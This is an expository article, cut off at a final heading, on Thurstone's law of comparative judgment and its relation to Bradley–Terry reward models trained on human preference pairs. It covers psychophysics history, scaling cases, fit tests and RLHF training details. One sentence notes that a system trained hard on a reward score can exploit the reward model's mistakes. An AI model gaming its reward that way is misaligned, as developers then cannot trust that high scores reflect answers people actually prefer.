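# Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and active pair selection in reward modelling from human preferences

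## Comparing instead of rating, from lifted weights to AI answers

Pairwise comparison is a method of measurement in which a judge sees two items and picks the one with more of some quality, without giving a number to either. A statistical model then uses many such choices to infer a latent scale, an unobserved line on which each item has one position. The method developed in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a mathematical form, the law of comparative judgment. AI developers now collect the same kind of comparison by asking people to read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. They use many of these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a single score.

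### Why psychologists stopped asking for numbers

People who use numbers to rate what they perceive can keep only a few levels apart. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and named it by its assigned number. They never confused two or three tones, often confused five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen. On average, a listener could distinguish about six pitches without error. The figure was about five for loudness, about four for the saltiness of a solution, and ten to fifteen for the position of a pointer between two marks. The pointer figure was the largest for any stimulus that varied in only one respect. Spreading the tones further apart barely helped. A listener who could name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another still failed when the experimenter mixed all ten.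 This suggests that the difficulty lies more in comparing each tone with a remembered standard than in hearing the differences.

Miller's limit applies to stimuli that vary in one respect. When tones varied in six respects at once, listeners could sort them into about 150 categories, so the limit of six categories is a poor guide to how people rate essays or conversations. The trouble with rating essays is that judges use different standards. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi (2011) gave one student paper to ninety teachers from a single school district, all trained on the same list of writing traits. The 73 who marked it out of 100 gave it scores from 50 to 96. The student's paper argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi conceded that the teachers' own views may have widened the spread. But the 1912 study by Starch and Elliott that Brimi was repeating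 had found ranges of 35 or 40 points on a single paper.

Comparison removes one source of this disagreement. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* points out that consistent harshness or leniency cancels out, since a teacher who takes ten points off everything still puts the better essay first. The broader claim that people are better at comparing than at rating has less support than its popularity suggests. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), a review of the use of comparative judgement in school examinations, found that the method's advocates rarely cite anything for the claim beyond Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. They also tend to quote Laming's view that all judgements are comparisons but leave out his addition that they are "little better than ordinal". The review also raises the practical concern that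 a judge of two long texts has to remember the first while reading the second, whereas Thurstone's judges could take in a handwriting sample almost at a glance.

Pairs also don't necessarily give a better order than other comparative methods. Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, had people judge weights, handwriting and their degree of belief in various propositions, once in pairs and once by ranking the whole set. The two orders correlated at .987 on average, and ranking took less time and effort. But repeated judgments of the same pair directly record how often people waver between the two items, which had long interested psychophysicists.

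### Weber, Fechner and the just noticeable difference

Under Weber's law, pairs of stimuli that people tell apart equally often have the same ratio of magnitudes. If people can just distinguish 100 grams from 110, they can just distinguish 200 from 220. Fechner's law is a claim about sensation itself, that perceived strength grows with the logarithm of physical magnitude, $S = K \log R$. The smallest increase that people can detect is called the just noticeable difference, and it has no sharp boundary.

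As the difference between two weights shrinks, judgements become inconsistent, and the same observer may give opposite answers about the same pair at different times. Psychologists therefore had to pick a success rate to stand for "noticeable". Thurstone reports in *Psychophysical Analysis* that they often chose, arbitrarily, 75 per cent correct when the only permitted answers were "higher" and "lower". In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he uses the inconsistency to measure how far apart items are. The more often an observer confuses two items, the closer together they must lie on the scale. If an observer never wavered, the judgements would reveal the order of the items but not the distances between them.

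Both older laws need a physical magnitude, $R$, such as grams. The perceived excellence of handwriting has no such physical measure. Thurstone's law doesn't need $R$, because it converts the proportion of judgements favouring one item into a distance, measured in units of how much perception fluctuates. Thurstone explains in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that this also removes the idea of a correct answer. The proportions record how often judges made the same choice, and there is no outside standard for calling any choice wrong.

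That made it possible to scale preferences, and Thurstone did so almost at once. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago compared 21 nationalities and races in every possible pair, 210 in all, and underlined the one in each pair they would rather associate with. Thurstone knew that religion, prejudice and ignorance would influence the answers, and deliberately left the group mixed to make the test severe.

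### How developers build a reward model

After its first training, a language model can continue a text, but it is no more inclined to continue it helpfully than harmfully. Developers can change this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to human choices and then train the AI system to score well on it. In an early demonstration that didn't involve language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found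 comparisons easier to give in some domains.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model imitates answers that people have written. They then collect preferences by sampling two answers to a prompt and asking a rater to choose one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example in which the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The record doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

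The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that predicts the next word; here a small layer turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer into one number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that two statisticians published in 1952. In words, the log odds of choosing one answer over another (the natural logarithm of the probability of that choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice) equal the difference between their scores. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers and $r$ for the score,

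$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores. They should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88 per cent when it leads by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Thurstone's scale of nationalities also had an arbitrary zero, which he set at "American".

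Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two. When it trails, training pushes its score up and the other answer's score down.

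In the last step, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the system's behaviour drifts from that of the fine-tuned model it started as, because a system trained hard to raise its score can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the system on the preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

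This recipe is now only part of the training that follows a model's first stage. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a single pass in 2022, followed by repeated rounds of RLHF, then recipes from 2024 onwards that add rewards a program can check, and then models that developers assemble from many specialists. A team can skip the reward model when every prompt has a checkable answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this to keep the noise of a learned reward out of training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage but uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. Human comparisons still matter for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness, and developers may use a reward model without ever seeing the human choices it was trained on.

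### The two practices side by side

| | Psychophysics | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Weights, tones, handwriting, nationalities; a small fixed set | Answers that language models generate; an open-ended supply |
| Judgements per pair | Ideally several hundred from one observer; in the nationality study, one from each of 239 students | No agreed number; the standard formulation records one choice per comparison |
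| Judges | One practised observer, or a group who all see the same pairs | Mostly paid annotators; also users of a product, or another AI model |
| Use of the scale | To describe perception or attitudes | To score answers nobody has judged, and to train an AI system |

The gap in the second row causes most of the difficulty. Thurstone's method starts from a proportion, and a pair judged only once can only give 0 or 100 per cent. In the nationality study, Thurstone threw out every proportion above 97 or below 3 per cent as too unreliable to use. A reward model gets round this by pooling evidence across different prompts and answers through one shared network, but nobody can look up how often raters would have preferred one answer to the other in a given pair. Some annotation involves several raters for each answer, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes merging their labels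 as the usual next step.

Many annotation forms ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the annotator's reply to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert. For the latest models, the shares of preference data that come from people and from AI judges are not public.

### What would count as success

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single latent scale fits raters' choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, and it can be checked with enough judgements. Suppose raters choose answer A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Under the formula, the scores must be one point apart at each step, so raters should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all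 three results. Scores that rank the answers A, B, C would still predict the majority's choice in every pair, so checking only the predicted winners would miss the problem.

The method transfers if scores fitted to some pairs predict the proportions in other pairs about as closely as raters' own inconsistency allows. As a rough guide, the scale fitted to the choices of Thurstone's students missed the observed proportions by three percentage points on average, while the proportions for 21 pairs that appeared twice on the form differed by two points between showings. That is a close fit, but Thurstone checked it on the same pairs that had produced the scale, which is easier than predicting new ones. A scale that fits the pooled choices well could also describe few of the individual raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that combining many raters' choices does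 not recover a neutral "human preference", since the resulting score depends partly on how the developers sampled and merged the labels.

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. 21 nationalities make 210 pairs, and 1,000 answers to one prompt would make 499,500. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection a critical bottleneck. Active pair selection is meant to save some of that money by using the labels collected so far to decide which pair to show next, but it doesn't always work better than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues sent people the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that this made performance worse in some tasks.

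A selection rule succeeds if it gets a better result than randomly drawn pairs from the same number of human choices, by a margin larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. The result could be measured by the reward model's predictions on pairs it has not seen. The final AI system is a more demanding test, because RLHF aims to maximise how much people would prefer that system's answers, minus the penalty for drift, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) formulates it. It also matters who makes the choices. Many experiments could save money by using a simulated annotator, a program that supplies the labels in place of a person. If that program draws its choices from a Bradley–Terry model, a single scale fits them by construction, and a selection rule that beats random selection there may still lose to it with human raters.

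## How Thurstone's law turns choices into a scale

Thurstone's 1927 paper explains inconsistent choices by supposing that a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. A handwriting specimen may seem slightly better than usual today and slightly worse tomorrow. Thurstone calls whatever happens in the judge on one occasion a discriminal process, which in plain words is the judge's impression of the item at that moment. Readers may think of this process as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", since the mathematics doesn't depend on which it is.

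The impression an item evokes most often, called its modal discriminal process, marks its position on the scale. On a given occasion, the impression may fall above or below that position, and the distance between the two is the discriminal deviation. The standard deviation of an item's impressions is its discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous item that looks excellent on some days and mediocre on others has a large dispersion.

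When a judge compares A with B, the gap between the two impressions is the discriminal difference. The judge picks whichever item makes the higher impression. Thurstone concedes that this rule probably fails when the gap is tiny, but ignores the problem.

Thurstone defines the scale in an unusual way, as whatever spacing makes impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He does not assume that they are normal to begin with, because that would imply that a scale already exists on which to plot them. For a single item, such a spacing can always be found by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. The definition becomes an empirical claim only when there are several items, because the spacing that makes one item's impressions normal must do the same for neighbouring items. Thurstone thought experiments could test this, and wrote that a flat, rectangular distribution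 would produce gross discrepancies with the data. He had not shown that the normal curve fits best, but he said that doing so would be "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" in psychological measurement.

### The equation

The law gives the distance between two items on this scale:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two items, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their discriminal dispersions. The correlation $r$ describes how far the two impressions rise and fall together within one judgement. Only $x_{12}$ comes directly from the experiment. It is the proportion of judgements favouring item 1, converted into standard deviations with a table of the normal curve. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 69 per cent about 0.5, and 84 per cent about 1, while proportions below 50 per cent give negative numbers.

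Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the equation in modern notation. If both impressions vary normally, so does the difference between them. Its average is $S_1 - S_2$, and its standard deviation is the square root in Thurstone's equation. The judge picks item 1 whenever the difference is above zero, so the probability of that choice is the share of the bell curve that lies above zero:

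$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the normal curve up to $x$. Solving for $S_1 - S_2$ gives Thurstone's law.

The dispersions matter because the same proportion can correspond to different distances. Earlier makers of handwriting scales had assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a counterexample with three specimens. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies above A by a distance equal to A's dispersion, and C lies above B by a distance equal to B's dispersion. The second difference is therefore 1.5 times the first, yet judges would notice each of them 71 per cent of the time.

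The correlation matters too, and Thurstone gave two reasons it might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. But an unusually fine specimen may make the one beside it look worse, and this contrast makes the correlation negative. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, and slight for complicated things such as handwriting or children's drawings.

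Suppose both dispersions equal 1 and judges favour one item over another 69 per cent of the time. With no correlation, the items lie about 0.7 apart. With a correlation of 0.5 from shared moods, they lie 0.5 apart, and with a correlation of −0.5 from contrast, they lie almost 0.9 apart. A researcher who knows only the 69 per cent figure can't tell which of these cases applies.

### Five cases

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair gives one equation. If every pair had its own correlation, there would be as many unknown correlations as equations, plus the unknown positions and dispersions, so adding more items would never help. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, which add assumptions to simplify the problem.

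| Case | What it adds | Unknowns for $n$ items | Fewest items that give enough equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions; the same correlation for every pair | $2n-1$ | 5 |
| II | A group of judges, each seeing each pair once | $2n-1$ | 5 |
| III | Zero correlation | $2n-2$ | 4 |
| IV | Dispersions that differ only slightly | $2n-2$ | 4 |
| V | Equal dispersions | $n-1$ | 2 |

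In Case I, each of the $n$ items has a position and a dispersion, which makes $2n$ unknowns. Using one item's position as the zero of the scale and its dispersion as the unit removes two unknowns, and the shared correlation adds one. Case I needs at least five items, which give ten equations for nine unknowns, because four give only six equations for seven. Even then, one person has to judge every pair often enough to give a stable proportion. Thurstone later called Case I "not ordinarily feasible" in *The Measurement of Value*.

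In Case II, many judges each compare a pair once, instead of one judge comparing it repeatedly. The dispersion therefore includes disagreement between people as well as variation in each person's own judgements. Normality, which was true by definition for a single judge, becomes an assumption about the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudice.

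Case III sets the correlation to zero and so removes the last term under the square root. Case IV gets rid of the root itself. If the two dispersions are close, the equation is approximately

$$S_1 - S_2 = 0.707\,x_{12}(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2),$$

which was far easier to solve by hand. The approximation is good. When one dispersion is 1 and the other 1.5, the top of the range that Thurstone recommended, it understates the distance by about 2 per cent.

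Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal and uses their common value as the unit, which gives $S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$. Thurstone recommended it for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. He expected Case IV to be the most useful, but researchers mostly chose Case V.

The statistician Frederick Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V works just as well if the correlations are all equal, whereas Thurstone had thought they must be zero. A correlation that is the same for every pair multiplies every distance by the same number, which does not matter because the unit is arbitrary. Mosteller could easily imagine attitude statements with correlations of .34, .38 and .42, but found it hard to imagine a set with no correlations at all. A judge's generous mood is therefore harmless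 if it affects all pairs alike, but contrast that is stronger in some pairs than in others would still distort the scale.

### From two proportions to a third

Suppose that judges choose A over B 69 per cent of the time, and B over C 69 per cent of the time. In Case V, each proportion converts to an $x$ of 0.496. Distances on a line add up, so the $x$ for A against C must be 0.992. This corresponds to 84 per cent in the normal table, so the scale predicts how often judges would choose A over C even though nobody has compared them.

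The Bradley–Terry model adds log odds instead. Odds of 69 to 31 are 2.23 to 1, and adding two equal log odds squares the odds, giving 4.95 to 1, or 83 per cent. The two models' predictions differ by about 0.7 of a percentage point. Detecting this gap would take roughly 10,000 judgements of A against C, even if the other two proportions were known exactly.

The difference grows as items get further apart. The table below extends the example to a chain in which judges prefer each item to the next 69 per cent of the time. It also adds the rectangular distribution that Thurstone rejected.

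| Steps apart | Case V (normal) | Bradley–Terry (logistic) | Rectangular impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 100% |

Even the rectangular distribution causes no problem when items are two steps apart. Thurstone's gross discrepancies would have to come from pairs that are far apart on the scale, where judges nearly always agree and a few stray choices change the estimate a lot. At five steps, Bradley–Terry predicts that judges will choose the weaker item 1.8 per cent of the time and Case V predicts 0.7 per cent, which is a large relative difference but only about one percentage point.

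Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry can both be derived from the same account of impressions. In Bradley–Terry, according to Tsukida and Gupta, the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, and the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve. With the same spread, this curve is slightly steeper than the normal curve in the middle and has fatter tails. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, describe a psychological reason for choosing between the models. An impression that is the average of many small signals will be roughly normal, which leads to Thurstone's model, while one that is the largest of those signals leads to Bradley–Terry. A rater who weighs up everything in an answer would be closer to Thurstone's model, and one who reacts to its single most striking feature would be closer to Bradley–Terry.

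In practice, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models are usually very similar. For example, the Personality Project's *A Theory of Data* simulates a chess tournament in which 16 players each play every other player once, with results generated by a logistic rule. Normal scores with a normal curve and logistic scores with a logistic curve both gave a fit of .67. Using one kind of score with the other curve lowered the fit only to .66.

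So the change from Thurstone's curve to the logistic one gives little reason to doubt that his method carries over to reward models. The assumptions that the two models share matter more. In its usual form, Bradley–Terry gives every item the same spread of impressions, as Case V does. Both models also belong to a larger family, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines by the rule that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. Every model in the family satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if judges favour A over B and B over C, they must choose A over C at least as often as they choose the favourite in the more lopsided of those two pairs. In the example, A must beat C at least 69 per cent of the time, so no model in the family could fit a result of 60 per cent.

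### Fitting the scale and checking it

Real proportions rarely fit a scale exactly. Suppose that judges in the example choose A over C 80 per cent of the time, rather than the predicted 84. The three proportions then give $x$ values of 0.496, 0.496 and 0.842, and no three points on a line have those distances between them. Thurstone's usual procedure averages each item's $x$ values against all the items, counting zero for the item against itself. Here that puts A at 0.446, B at 0 and C at −0.446. These positions predict proportions of 67, 67 and 81 per cent, against observed values of 69, 69 and 80. Mosteller showed that this averaging gives a least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in the $x$ values.

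Averaging fails when every judge chooses the same item in a pair, because a proportion of 100 per cent converts to an infinite distance. Tsukida and Gupta instead recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the positions that make the observed choices most probable and can use unanimous pairs. Reward models are also trained by maximum likelihood.

The basic check on a fitted scale is to compare its predictions with the observed proportions. Thurstone did this in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, using data from 250 pupils at a Chicago high school who had compared all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and races. The Case V scale put Canadians 1.32 units above Spaniards, which implies that 82.5 per cent of pupils should prefer Canadians, and 79.9 per cent did. Over all 78 pairs, the average error was 3.6 percentage points.

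Thurstone then repeated the analysis under Case III, which allows each item its own dispersion, and the average error fell to 2.5 points. He preferred Case III because of the smaller error, but it had twelve more numbers to adjust, and extra freedom usually brings predictions closer to the data used to fit them. The pattern of errors under Case V supports his conclusion better. The largest errors came in pairs that included Jews, the group towards which the pupils' attitudes varied most according to the Case III estimates. Errors would follow this pattern if dispersions really were unequal.

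An average error also needs a standard of comparison, since proportions vary by chance even if the model is exactly right. Mosteller (1951) supplied one in the third part of *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*. Chance variation is larger for proportions near 50 per cent than for those near 0 or 100, so Mosteller first converts every proportion $p$ into an angle, $\theta = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Measured in degrees, the angle has a variance of about $821/n$ whatever the true proportion, where $n$ is the number of judgements per pair. The test adds up the squared gaps between fitted angles $\theta''$ and observed angles $\theta'$:

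$$\chi^2 = \frac{n}{821}\sum(\theta'' - \theta')^2$$

If the sum is much larger than chance would produce, the experimenter rejects Case V. With $k$ items, the test has $(k-1)(k-2)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs minus the $k-1$ adjustable positions on the scale. With two items, the test has no degrees of freedom because the scale can always fit a single proportion.

Mosteller tried the test on the 1948 American League baseball season, in which each pair of the eight teams played about 22 games. The test statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than 80 per cent of the time. Other seasons tended to fit too well. Mosteller thought this was probably because each pair's record mixed home and away games. If a team wins a quarter of its games at one ground and three quarters at the other, its total varies less than it would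 if every game were a coin toss, which makes the fit look better than it is.

Passing the test is weak evidence for Case V when there are few judgements. Mosteller considered three items that lie close together, with 48 judgements of each pair. If the true proportion for one pair is 12.5 percentage points away from what a single scale allows, the test rejects the scale only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the scale is correct. By the same formula, rejecting it 84 per cent of the time would take 432 judgements per pair. In the example above, where A beat C 80 per cent of the time instead of 84, the test would need more than 900 judgements per pair to reach the 5 per cent threshold.

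The test can detect items that differ in more than one respect, because the distances between them usually don't add up. It is very poor at detecting impressions that aren't normally distributed, but this didn't trouble Mosteller, who regarded normality as mainly a "computational device". A bigger problem is that it can miss a single item with an unusual dispersion if that item is near the middle of the scale.

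In Thurstone's studies of nationalities, the same people judged many pairs. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, pointed out that individual tastes then make the chance errors in different pairs correlated. Mosteller's formula does not account for this correlation and tends to accept Case V when it is false.

Some measures of fit are much less demanding still. The psychologist William Revelle, in the Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, generated 100 random rankings of five items, converted them into pairwise choices and fitted a Case V scale. The fit was practically perfect, though the data were meaningless. The index he used is

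$$\text{fit} = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared observed proportions}}.$$

When rankings are random, every proportion is close to 50 per cent. The fitted scale therefore gives the five items nearly equal values and predicts nearly 50 per cent for every pair. A typical error is then at most about five percentage points. Its square is about one hundredth of the square of 50, so the index is roughly .99.

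The chess tournament scored only .67 on the same kind of index, although its players had real differences in ability that followed the model exactly. Each pair of players met only once, and no model can closely predict single wins and losses. The index depends heavily on how many judgements each proportion is based on, so it is a poor way to compare datasets.

Revelle's random data would usually pass Mosteller's test too, and in a sense this would be correct, since five tied items do fit on one scale. To find out whether the scale is useful, a researcher also has to check whether it predicts choices better than a guess of 50 per cent for every pair.

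### What a good fit says about the scale

In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone wrote that his original aim was to find a theory that could fill in erased entries in a table of proportions from those that remained. Filling them in correctly is evidence that a few positions on a line summarise many choices. For the 13 nationalities, Case V reduced 78 proportions to 12 adjustable numbers.

It is much weaker evidence that judges have such a line in their minds. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct", and wrote that if it had any physical reality, he had no idea what that might be. His caution is supported by the fact that quite different processes lead to the same formulas. Hamilton and colleagues describe one that involves no impressions. Two teams score at random moments, each at its own average rate, and the first to score wins. The probability that a team wins follows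 the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the winner is instead the first to reach some very large number of points, the probabilities approach Thurstone's model. A researcher therefore can't tell from a good fit to either curve which kind of process produced the choices.

The size of large gaps on the scale also depends on the curve. If judges split 99 to 1 on one pair and 69 to 31 on another, the items in the first pair lie 4.7 times as far apart as those in the second under the normal curve, and 5.7 times as far apart under the logistic curve. Both curves put the items in each pair in the same order and give nearly the same small gaps. Psychologists who only wanted to put specimens in order could ignore the difference in large gaps. It matters more in RLHF, where training raises the average score across many prompts, and a large gain on one prompt can outweigh small losses on several others.

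## From scores for items to a reward function

Thurstone had 250 judgements for each of the 78 pairs in the nationality study. A dataset for a reward model instead contains many thousands of answers, most of which appear in only one pair, judged once. Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers in 5,000 separate pairs, once each. Every pair is then unanimous, so Thurstone's method puts its two answers infinitely far apart. No chain of comparisons links one pair to another, so the method also can't place answers from different pairs on a common scale.

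Some uses of pairwise comparison in AI are still close to Thurstone's. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with the chatbot arena, where people compare answers from competing language models. The arena produced more than 1.7 million comparisons of only 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, $N$ answers often come with only $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. Separate scores would also be of little use, because RLHF needs scores for answers that the AI system hasn't written yet.

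### Logistic regression on feature differences

The solution is older than language models. In 1973, Springall proposed calculating each item's score from its features instead of estimating every score separately. Sports analysts do something similar when they predict how a new team will perform from its players and funding. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of features and $w$ a list of weights, so that the score is $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

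$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Its input is the difference between the two answers' features, and it has no constant term. If $y_i^+$ is the answer that the rater chose in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one the rater rejected, training looks for the weights that minimise

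$$L(w) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)]\big).$$

Suppose the score depends on just two features: whether an answer cites a source (weight 1.5) and its length in hundreds of words (weight −0.5). A 200-word answer with a source then scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point more than a 100-word answer without one, so raters should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The model makes the same prediction for every other pair with the same difference in features, whatever the prompt. A thousand such pairs with one judgement each can therefore be as informative as a thousand judgements of one pair. But the model has to give equal scores to answers with equal features. It also assumes that citing a source adds as much to the score of a recipe as to that of medical advice, unless another feature represents the combination of source and topic.

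In a real reward model, the features are the numbers in the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer. Training usually changes the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Training matches ordinary logistic regression exactly only if the developer freezes the features and trains just the last layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case as logistic regression on reward differences.

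Thurstone's items needed comparisons to link them, and a reward model similarly needs training pairs whose answers differ in its features. If the two answers in every training pair had the same length, no amount of data could determine the weight on length. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. When connectivity is low, two reward models can make nearly the same predictions for the training pairs but disagree about the answers the developer wants to score.

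They tested the idea by training a last layer on frozen features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They then measured how well all four reward models predicted preferences in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, as labelled by another reward model. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the best accuracy, 82.2 per cent. The SHP dataset came next with 78.4 per cent and had the highest connectivity to the test pairs. The other two, which emphasise safety, had much lower connectivity and reached 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the one with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than the next lowest.

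### A separate constant for every prompt

Any feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward model therefore has a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt, whereas Thurstone's scale had only one. Suppose two recipes score 2 and 1, and two pieces of medical advice score −3 and −4. The scores would fit the raters' choices equally well if both medical scores were nine points higher, so they can't show whether the better recipe is a better answer than the medical advice.

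This makes individual scores hard to interpret. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a reward model whose scores on a benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that arbitrary constants don't affect the training loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers within a prompt, so the usual checks can't detect them.

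In theory, the constants don't change the best possible system in RLHF under the usual penalty for drift, because each constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. They can still affect how training reaches that system. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that they change the updates made by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but not those made by DPO. They are a more obvious problem for a developer who wants every answer to stay above a fixed level of quality, since the same cut-off would represent different levels of quality for different prompts.

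Ratings can fix the constants, because training a model to predict them penalises it when its scores for a prompt are all too high or too low. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to do this with coarse labels. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" on some of the training answers shift probability towards the top, middle and bottom thirds of the scale, respectively.

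Comparing answers to different prompts could also fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this, but their labels came from an existing reward model. If that model had been trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt, whether it scored a recipe above medical advice would depend on constants that its training data had not determined.

Even if the constants were known, the scores might not show how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and an answer without dangerous medical advice to one with it. Bradley–Terry would then assign both improvements a similar gap. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that knows only which answer is better within each prompt can always find the system a developer would prefer. Their proof uses two systems, each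 better than the other on one prompt. Two developers could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical data, so the algorithm would choose the same system for both, although one of them would prefer the other system.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Raters reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. In one test, the two systems differed on only three prompts, so raters could say directly which system they preferred. Training on the amounts picked the preferred system in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. The evidence from full-scale training is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9 per cent with the amounts and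 3.8 per cent without them, a difference of about ten prompts.

### Whether the order of answers is enough

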